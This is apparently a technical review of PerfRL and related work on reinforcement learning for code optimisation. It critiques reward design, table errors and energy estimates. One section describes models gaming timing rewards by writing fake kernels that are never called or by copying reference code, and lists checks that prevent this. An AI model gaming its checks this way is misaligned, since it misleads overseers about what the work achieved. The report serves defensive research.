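The SFT loss favours the wrong program because the tie rule selects random 1 as the one to imitate. Training therefore raises the probability of every token in the version that is barely faster. The ranking loss also raises the model's score for the dataset's program at first, but stops once that score is no longer below those of the copy and random 2. After that, training directly raises the probability of random 1 only.

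If random 1 had failed its tests, the model would have imitated the dataset's program instead. The dataset's large improvements therefore have the most influence early in training, when the model's own candidates usually fail. Once the model can reliably make small improvements, it imitates those instead of the dataset's programs.

Timing noise adds to the problem, because a program can earn the top reward with any speedup, however small. An exact copy of the original will sometimes run slightly faster by chance. If that copy is a random sample, it gets a reward of 2 and becomes the target, ahead of a dataset program that is truly faster. Duan and colleagues write that their approach encourages small changes to the input program, as one would expect from these rules.

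Duan and colleagues could have avoided these ties by ranking the passing programs by their measured times.

### The results

Duan and colleagues tested PerfRL on about 1,000 Python programs and compared it with results they copied from the PIE paper. Madaan and colleagues fine-tuned CodeGen, a family of open code models, on PIE. The exception is the first row, where the model only saw one example in its prompt. They also gave Codex examples in the prompt, without training it.

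| Model | Parameters | Programs improved | Average speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, one example | 16 billion | 2.2% | 1.55 |
| CodeGen, fine-tuned | 2 billion | 8.2% | 2.32 |
| CodeGen, fine-tuned | 16 billion | 14.6% | 1.69 |
| Codex | not given | 14.3% | 2.70 |
| CodeT5, 24 passes of SFT | 60 million | 0.5% | 2.27 |
| PerfRL | 60 million | 2.8% | 4.93 |

The third row contains a copying mistake. In the PIE paper, 14.6% and 1.69 are the results for Codex without any examples. The fine-tuned CodeGen with 16 billion parameters improved 7.9% of the programs, with an average speedup of 2.46. Both versions of the PerfRL paper contain the error, which makes this CodeGen model appear to have improved almost twice as many programs as it did, with a smaller average speedup.

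PerfRL improved 2.8% of programs, compared with 0.5% for the baseline. That is 5.6 times as many, or an increase of 2.3 percentage points, but the abstract of *Leveraging Reinforcement Learning and Large Language Models for Code Optimization* reports it as "an increase of 5.6%". The increase of 2.2 that the abstract gives for speedup is also a ratio, 4.93 divided by 2.27.

The speedups are averaged over very few programs, 28 (2.8%) and 5 (0.5%) out of 1,000, so one exceptional case can change the average a lot. If 27 of PerfRL's 28 programs had a speedup of 2, the last one would need a speedup of 84 to bring the average to 4.93. A speedup that large is possible, since replacing a loop with a formula can remove nearly all of a program's work.

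The 28 programs may not be independent either. *ECO* (2025) describes PIE's C++ test set as severely imbalanced, with far more programs for some contest problems than for others, and uses a balanced subset of 255 programs. If the Python test set has the same imbalance, several of PerfRL's successes could be the same optimization applied to different people's solutions to one problem.

### Two values for runtime reduction

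Only the runtime reductions changed between the two versions of PerfRL's results:

| Model | Average speedup | Reduction, first version | Reduction, revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, 16 billion, one example | 1.55 | 25.05% | 35.48% |
| CodeGen, 2 billion | 2.32 | 48.23% | 56.90% |
| CodeGen, 16 billion (miscopied) | 1.69 | 51.25% | 40.83% |
| Codex | 2.70 | 53.49% | 62.96% |
| CodeT5, SFT only | 2.27 | 53.42% | 55.95% |
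| PerfRL | 4.93 | 36.93% | 79.72% |

PerfRL went from the second-lowest reduction in the table to the highest. Every figure in the revised column equals

(1 − 1 / average speedup) × 100

For PerfRL, 1 − 1 / 4.93 gives 79.72%. The formula is correct for a single program, but it doesn't convert an average speedup into an average reduction. For example, two programs with speedups of 9 and 1.1 have reductions of 88.9% and 9.1%, which average 49%. Their average speedup is 5.05, for which the formula gives 80%.

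The first version's column is more reliable. Its reductions for CodeGen and Codex match those in the PIE paper, which the revision still cites as the source of its own figures for those models. The revision also still defines the measure as an average over the improved programs, and for CodeGen with 16 billion parameters, it applies the formula to the miscopied speedup.

For PerfRL, the first version's average speedup of 4.93 and average running-time reduction of 37% suggest that a few programs account for most of the average speedup. If all 28 programs had a speedup near 4.93, the average reduction would have been near 80%. Both averages would be about right if 25 programs ran 1.42 times faster and three ran 34 times faster. Many other combinations would fit, but in all of them the speedups vary widely. The SFT-only model shows little sign of such variation, since its reduction of 53% is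 close to the 56% expected if its five speedups were equal.

A typical success for PerfRL was probably a modest one, then, which fits a reward that treats all improvements alike.

### Were the results "similar or better"?

The first version's abstract describes PerfRL's results as similar to existing models' results, and the revised abstract describes them as "similar or better". Only the CodeGen model given a single example improved a smaller share of programs than PerfRL. Fine-tuned CodeGen improved nearly three times as many programs as PerfRL, and Codex improved about five times as many.

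PerfRL had the highest average speedup, but each model's average covers a different set of programs. A model that succeeds on 28 very inefficient programs can have a higher average than one that also makes smaller improvements to a hundred others. Later researchers have avoided this problem by including failures in the average. *ECO*, for example, assigns a speedup of 1 to any program that the model breaks or slows down.

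The table below does the same for PerfRL, using the published averages. It counts each program that a model failed to improve as having a speedup of 1 and a reduction of 0. It uses the correct figures for CodeGen and the first version's reductions.

| Model | Average speedup, all programs | Average reduction, all programs |
|---|---|---|
| CodeT5, SFT only | 1.01 | 0.3% |
| PerfRL | 1.11 | 1.0% |
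| CodeGen, 2 billion | 1.11 | 4.0% |
| CodeGen, 16 billion | 1.12 | 4.0% |
| Codex | 1.24 | 7.6% |

PerfRL is level with the CodeGen models on speedup, so "similar" has some basis, but its runtime reduction is about a quarter of theirs. The two measures give different results because a program that runs 34 times faster adds 33 to the total speedup, while its runtime can't fall by more than 100%. Codex is ahead on both measures. PerfRL is "better" only on average speedup among the few programs it improved.

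The tests themselves also differed:

- Duan and colleagues averaged three timing runs, without the significance test that the PIE researchers applied to 25.
- PerfRL kept two candidate programs for each input, while the CodeGen and Codex results in the comparison came from one.
- Only 76.4% of the original test programs ran within five seconds on Duan and colleagues' server, but they kept the rest in the test set to match the earlier work.

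The looser timing check and the second candidate favour PerfRL. The programs that didn't run lower its result, but only slightly. Even if none of them could have counted as a success, PerfRL would have improved 3.7% of the remaining 764 programs.

In use, PerfRL is meant to generate several programs, run them all and keep only those that pass the tests and are faster. The PIE results for repeated sampling are therefore a relevant comparison, but Duan and colleagues leave them out. With 16 attempts per program, the smaller CodeGen improved 23.2% of the test programs and Codex improved 38.9%. Duan and colleagues don't report similar results for PerfRL, although it is small enough that extra attempts would take little compute.

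Larger models have improved a lot since then. In the later version of their paper, Madaan and colleagues gave GPT-4 four similar pairs of slow and fast programs in each prompt. It improved 51% of the C++ test programs with one attempt and 76% with eight.

### How much energy did it save?

The revision adds estimates of the energy used in training: 27,000 kilojoules for PerfRL, 51,840 for the smaller CodeGen and 311,040 for the larger one. These are not measurements. Each equals the maximum power of the GPUs multiplied by the training time:

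| Model | Maximum power | Training time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PerfRL | 250 W | 30 hours | 27,000 kJ |
| CodeGen, 2 billion | 600 W | 1 day | 51,840 kJ |
| CodeGen, 16 billion | 1,200 W | 3 days | 311,040 kJ |

Duan and colleagues write that PerfRL used 15 times less energy than the larger CodeGen, but 311,040 divided by 27,000 is about 11.5. They are right that PerfRL used half as much energy as the smaller CodeGen.

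The energy estimates cover only the GPUs. PerfRL also ran its candidate programs during training, on a server with 50 processor cores, whereas SFT on the PIE pairs runs no programs. Including the processors' energy would reduce PerfRL's advantage, particularly over the smaller CodeGen, which used about twice as much GPU energy but improved almost three times as many programs.

The saving is more convincing after training, because PerfRL's model has about one thirtieth as many parameters as the smaller CodeGen and so needs far less memory and computation to rewrite each program. For someone limited to a small device, a model that improves 2.8% of programs may be the only option.

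### The gain over fine-tuning

The best evidence in the paper is the comparison between PerfRL and CodeT5 with SFT alone. Both used the same 60-million-parameter model, the same dataset and the same number of passes, since eight steps of three passes make 24. PerfRL improved 28 programs and the SFT model improved 5.

This difference is too large to be explained by the choice of test programs. If the two models were equally good, each would have about 16.5 of the 33 successes, with a standard deviation of about 2.9, and 28 is about four standard deviations above that. Neither overlap between the two sets of programs nor a fault that affected both models equally would weaken the result. However, other training runs could give different results, because Duan and colleagues report only one run of each kind.

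During PerfRL's RRHF training, the share of validation programs that passed all tests and the share that ran faster both rose.

The comparison shows that a small model learned more when its training included its own programs and the results of running them, but not that the ranking loss was responsible. PerfRL also had better examples for its SFT loss than the baseline did, because these could include faster programs that the model had written itself, which are likely to be easier for such a small model to reproduce. Training on the best of the four candidates without the ranking loss, as Yuan and colleagues did for dialogue, would have separated the two effects. The revision has a heading for an ablation study, but the only comparison under it is the one with plain SFT.

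Duan and colleagues offer evidence that the model's own candidates were useful. At every step, more than about 20% of the training candidates compiled, passed their tests and ran faster, which they treat as more than the dataset's programs could account for. But one candidate in four came from the dataset, so those programs alone could have produced a rate of up to 25%. Only a higher rate would prove that the model contributed any of the successes.

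## Is a ranking enough when running time can be measured?

PerfRL timed every candidate program that passed its tests, but used only whether it was faster than the original. A full ranking would order the programs by speed, and a measured reward would also use the size of each improvement.

Suppose the original program takes 1.0 seconds and a model writes three correct replacements: a copy that also takes 1.0 seconds, a tweak that takes 0.95 and a rewrite that takes 0.1. PerfRL's levels would give them rewards of 1.3, 2 and 2. A full ranking could give them 0, 1 and 2 points, and a measured reward could be the share of running time saved: 0, 0.05 and 0.9. GRPO's formula, which subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation, puts all three on one scale:

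| Program | Time | Pass-or-faster levels | Full ranking | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 1.0 s | −1.41 | −1.22 | −0.77 |
| Tweak | 0.95 s | +0.71 | 0 | −0.65 |
| Rewrite | 0.1 s | +0.71 | +1.22 | +1.41 |

Only the measured reward discourages the tweak, which is barely faster than the copy. The levels encourage it as strongly as the rewrite, and the full ranking places it halfway between the copy and the rewrite.

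A ranking does protect against absurd measurements. Suppose the reward is the speedup and a timer fault records the copy at 0.001 seconds, a speedup of 1,000. The group's average reward jumps to 337, and the rewrite's advantage falls from +1.41 to −0.70. In a full ranking, the rewrite would only drop to second place, with an advantage of 0. Time saved is a safer measure than speedup because it can't exceed 100%. With the same fault, the rewrite's advantage would be +0.59.

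Small timing errors, however, can distort advantages more under a ranking than under time saved. If the timer records the tweak at 1.05 seconds, the tweak and the copy swap places in the ranking, and the tweak's advantage falls from 0 to −1.22. With time saved, it falls only from −0.65 to −0.76. GRPO's division can magnify small errors too. Three identical copies timed at 0.99, 1.00 and 1.01 seconds get advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22, exactly as in a ranking. Meta's *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* leaves out the division partly for this reason.

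They also reran unchanged programs to measure timing errors. On the machines that were doing the training, each program's position among a fixed set of human solutions moved by 41 percentile points on average. On separate, isolated machines, it moved by about 3 points. A ranking based on timings from the training machines would have been close to useless.

### RLPF's staged reward

*RLPF*, released in July 2026, uses measured times but limits their influence. Its authors trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on PerfCodeBench, a set of tasks in C, C++, CUDA, Go, Java and Python. Each task comes with a slow baseline program, a faster one by an expert, and tests. The model writes eight programs per task, GRPO compares them, and a script checks each program in a fixed order:

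1. If the response contains no usable program, the reward is −0.05.
2. If the program doesn't compile, the reward is 0.
3. If it crashes, the reward is 0.05.
4. If it runs but gives a wrong output, the reward is 0.10.
5. If it passes, its running time determines the reward.

For correct programs, the formulas are

gap closed = (baseline time − program's time) / (baseline time − expert's time), limited to between 0 and 1

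reward = gap closed + 0.16 if faster than the baseline + 0.10 if at least as fast as the expert

A correct program always gets a reward of at least 0.15, so it ranks above every incorrect one. The reward for a failed program depends on the stage at which it fails, so GRPO can still compare the eight programs when all of them fail, as long as they fail at different stages.

If the expert's program takes 0.1 seconds, RLPF gives the copy a reward of 0.15, the tweak 0.22 and the rewrite 1.26. A timing error that makes the copy look very slightly faster than the baseline raises its reward only from 0.15 to 0.16, compared with 1.3 to 2 in PerfRL. This tolerance of timing errors is useful because RLPF times each program only once during training.

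The abstract reports a rise from 11.1% to 54.6% on the 306 test tasks. This is the share of tasks for which the model wrote a correct program that ran, not a measure of speed. The table also gives the speed results, and its last column averages the gap closed over all tasks, counting failures as zero.

| Reward used in training | Correct | Faster than baseline | At least as fast as expert | Gap closed |
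|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 11.1% | 8.2% | 5.6% | 8.1% |
| Correctness only | 50.0% | 31.7% | 16.3% | 29.0% |
| Running time only | 37.9% | 31.7% | 17.6% | 24.7% |
| Full RLPF reward | 54.6% | 46.4% | 25.8% | 38.6% |
| Without the baseline bonus | 40.5% | 32.0% | 18.3% | 25.4% |
| Without the expert bonus | 39.9% | 31.0% | 19.6% | 25.1% |
| Without levels for failures | 39.5% | 31.0% | 19.0% | 24.2% |

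Much of the gain came from writing valid code more often. The number of programs that failed to compile or run fell from 225 to 90. Among correct programs, the share that beat the baseline was already 74% before training, and RLPF raised it to 85%. Training for correctness alone gave a share of 63%, and this comparison is better evidence that the model learned about speed.

The last three rows are harder to believe. Removing a bonus of 0.10 for matching the expert lowered correctness by 15 points, although only programs that are already correct receive that bonus. Removing either of the other two parts lowered it by almost the same amount. Each figure comes from one training run, and the test tasks are far from independent, since ten families of similar tasks make up 143 of the 306. RLPF solved 141 of those 143 and only 26 of the other 163, so a model that learns or misses a single trick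 can gain or lose 16 tasks at once. The researchers say that the ablations don't establish that every component is necessary.

A simple "faster" label leaves out the size of the speedup. RLPF wrote 142 programs that beat their baselines, and PerfRL's top level would have rewarded them all equally. Their median speedup was 4.77, but 45 were at least ten times faster and 27 had a speedup below 1.05. In one family, 18 of 19 programs beat the baseline while closing only about 1% of the gap to the expert on average.

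Performance on unfamiliar tasks improved less. On EffiBench-X, a benchmark not used in training, RLPF's programs were 3.9% faster than the untrained model's on problems that both solved, compared with 1.1% for training on running time alone.

### Coarse rewards against measured speedups

RLPF's experiments don't include a reward based on levels of speed or on rank. For that comparison, the most striking result comes from GPU kernels, the small programs that do the heavy computation in neural networks. Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CUDA Agent*, trained a ByteDance model with 230 billion parameters to write and repeatedly revise kernels. They used PPO and four reward levels:

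| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Incorrect | −1 |
| Correct | 1 |
| Also more than 5% faster than ordinary PyTorch | 2 |
| Also more than 5% faster than PyTorch's compiler | 3 |

Dai and colleagues then trained a version whose reward for a correct kernel was its speedup over the compiler. On KernelBench, a set of 250 kernel-writing tasks, the model trained on levels beat the compiler on 96.8% of tasks, compared with 60.4% for the model trained on speedups. Its average speedup was also higher, at 2.11 compared with 1.25, even though the other model was trained to maximise speedup. They attribute the weaker results to outliers and a bias towards easy kernels, since a large speedup may only mean that the task left a lot of room for improvement.

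These levels differ from PerfRL's. If ordinary PyTorch took 1.0 seconds and the compiler 0.5, the copy and the tweak would both get 1 and the rewrite 3. The 5% margin avoids rewarding trivial gains and most timing noise, and the compiler gives the model a harder target than the original program.

The Meta researchers compared more kinds of reward on programming-contest problems with many human solutions. They used GRPO to train the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. The columns show how often one attempt was correct, and how often it was also among the fastest half or the fastest 30% of the human solutions.

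| Reward | Correct | Fastest 50% | Fastest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 46.9% | 20.6% | 9.3% |
| Correct, plus more for a shorter running time | 43.1% | 21.7% | 10.9% |
| Correct, plus more for a better rank among human solutions | 47.6% | 24.3% | 12.7% |
| Correct, plus a fixed bonus for the fastest 30% | 47.6% | 29.8% | 17.8% |
| Only if correct and in the fastest 30% | 46.2% | 31.3% | 19.1% |

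All five rows use the same improved tests, with larger inputs that separate fast programs from slow ones. A single run's score in the middle column can vary by about 1.4 points either way, so the first two rows are hard to tell apart there. The fixed bonus still clearly beat the exact rank. The researchers think that coarse rewards filter out some of the timing noise. Loosening the threshold to the fastest 80% reduced the score in the middle column to 22.9%, so the threshold has to be strict. PerfRL used about the loosest threshold possible, which was any improvement on a slow original.

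This is the closest published test of ranks against measured times, but it doesn't test RRHF's kind of ranking. It ranks a running time among those of human solutions, which shows how good the time is for that problem. RRHF ranks the model's own candidates against each other, so one of them comes first even if they are all slow.

The comparison also supports ranking every incorrect program below every correct one, as PerfRL does. When *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* added separate rewards for correctness and speed, fast but wrong programs earned partial credit, and correctness fell to 35.8%. When it rewarded speed alone, the model produced no correct programs.

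If the reward must be based on measured running time, compressing large speedups seems to help. *DRTriton* (2026) tested several reward formulas on a model with 1.5 billion parameters that writes kernels in Triton, a simpler language than CUDA. With a logarithmic reward, which treats an increase in speedup from 1 to 10 the same as one from 10 to 100, 18.6% of the model's kernels beat PyTorch. With four power functions, the share ranged from 2.1% to 14.4%, and it was highest for the function that grows most slowly.

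### Rankings within a group

Li, Chen and Tang (2026), in *LEAP*, come closer to RRHF's ranking. Their model writes eight kernels for each task and gets further attempts at some of those that fail. A kernel's reward depends on how it compares with the other seven:

reward = (number of worse kernels − number of better kernels) / 7

RRHF's ranking loss counts only misordered pairs of responses. Li and colleagues trained a model with a rank-based reward, and it solved 80.8% of KernelBench within three attempts, compared with 79.2% for fixed rewards, a difference of four tasks. However, they ranked kernels by how many attempts they needed, not by how fast they ran.

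*GOPO* (2026) makes a similar change to GRPO for chatbot requests, replacing the size of each reward with its rank. By step 175, its model had reached the reward that GRPO reached only at the end of training. But a reward model's scores are only loosely tied to quality, so ignoring their scale loses little. Seconds measure running time directly, so replacing them with ranks may not work as well.

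Others have built preference pairs from running times and trained with DPO. *Code-Optimise* (2024) pairs quick solutions with slow ones. It lists several alternatives to DPO, apparently including RRHF, but uses DPO because it is simple and widely used. *SkelDPO* (2026) sorts correct solutions by running time, measured repeatedly, and concentrates training on the parts of the code that most affect speed.

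Du, Luu and colleagues (2025), in *Afterburner*, set such pairs beside a measured reward. They trained Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters to improve programs over several rounds. After four rounds, the results on 300 test problems were:

| Training | Correct | Average share of human solutions matched or beaten on time |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on faster programs | 48.3% | 26.6% |
| DPO on fast and slow programs | 51.7% | 28.5% |
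| GRPO with measured improvement | 57.0% | 40.8% |

GRPO's large lead may not come from the measured reward. The DPO model learned from stored human solutions, while the GRPO model learned from programs it wrote during training. The GRPO model had also trained first on about 2,000 responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Training on newly sampled responses was enough to improve DPO a great deal in the chatbot and mathematics experiments described earlier, so it could account for much of the gap.

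### Programs that cheat the timer

Both rankings and measured rewards fail if the fastest program doesn't do the required work. In *AutoTriton* (2025), a model could get around the rules by writing a fake Triton kernel that the program never called. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) describes the same trick and explains that it makes the timings misleading. A model could also copy the PyTorch reference. The copy passes every correctness check and runs at the original speed, so the model earns any reward for correctness without writing a kernel.

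Such errors have misled researchers too. Dai and colleagues cite a kernel for which the company Sakana AI reported a 150-fold speedup in early 2025. Someone who reran it found that it was three times slower than the original.

A ranking limits the credit given to a fake speedup of 150, but the response with that speedup still ranks first. This is especially harmful in RRHF because the SFT loss trains the model to imitate that response.

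The remedy is better checking. Dai and colleagues prevented their model from editing the test and timing scripts, using PyTorch's ready-made functions or searching the web. They checked each kernel's outputs on five random inputs, ran it a few times before timing it, and averaged repeated measurements. *TritonRL* (2025) also uses several layers of checks against cheating.

### What RRHF could take from the clock

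Measuring running time is most useful to RRHF for identifying the fastest correct program. Ranking by time would remove PerfRL's ties and train the model to imitate that program, without changing the loss.

To limit the effect of timing noise on near-ties, RRHF could skip pairs whose times differ by less than about 5%, much as ITERTL skipped hardware programs of nearly equal quality. It could also multiply each pair's loss by the logarithm of the ratio of the two times, similar to how PanGu-Coder2's loss used differences in test scores. The tweak's lead over the copy would then get a weight of 0.05 and the rewrite's lead over the tweak a weight of 2.25, so the pair most likely to be in the wrong order would count about 44 times less.

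Neither change affects the SFT loss, which trains the model to imitate the best program equally strongly whether it is 1% faster or ten times faster. Requiring a minimum improvement, like the 5% margin for GPU kernels, would at least stop the model from imitating copies that only seemed faster because of timing noise. The results for demanding thresholds suggest requiring an even larger improvement, but then a small model would often produce no program that qualified and would depend on those in the dataset.

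None of these studies trains a model with RRHF's loss on programs ranked by measured time, so it is unclear whether the changes would help. A proper test would keep PerfRL's model, data and sampling method, and compare its four levels with a full ranking, a weighted ranking, and GRPO using RLPF's reward. Each would need several training runs. The ranking versions would need little more computation than PerfRL's 30 GPU-hours, compared with nearly 600 for RLPF.
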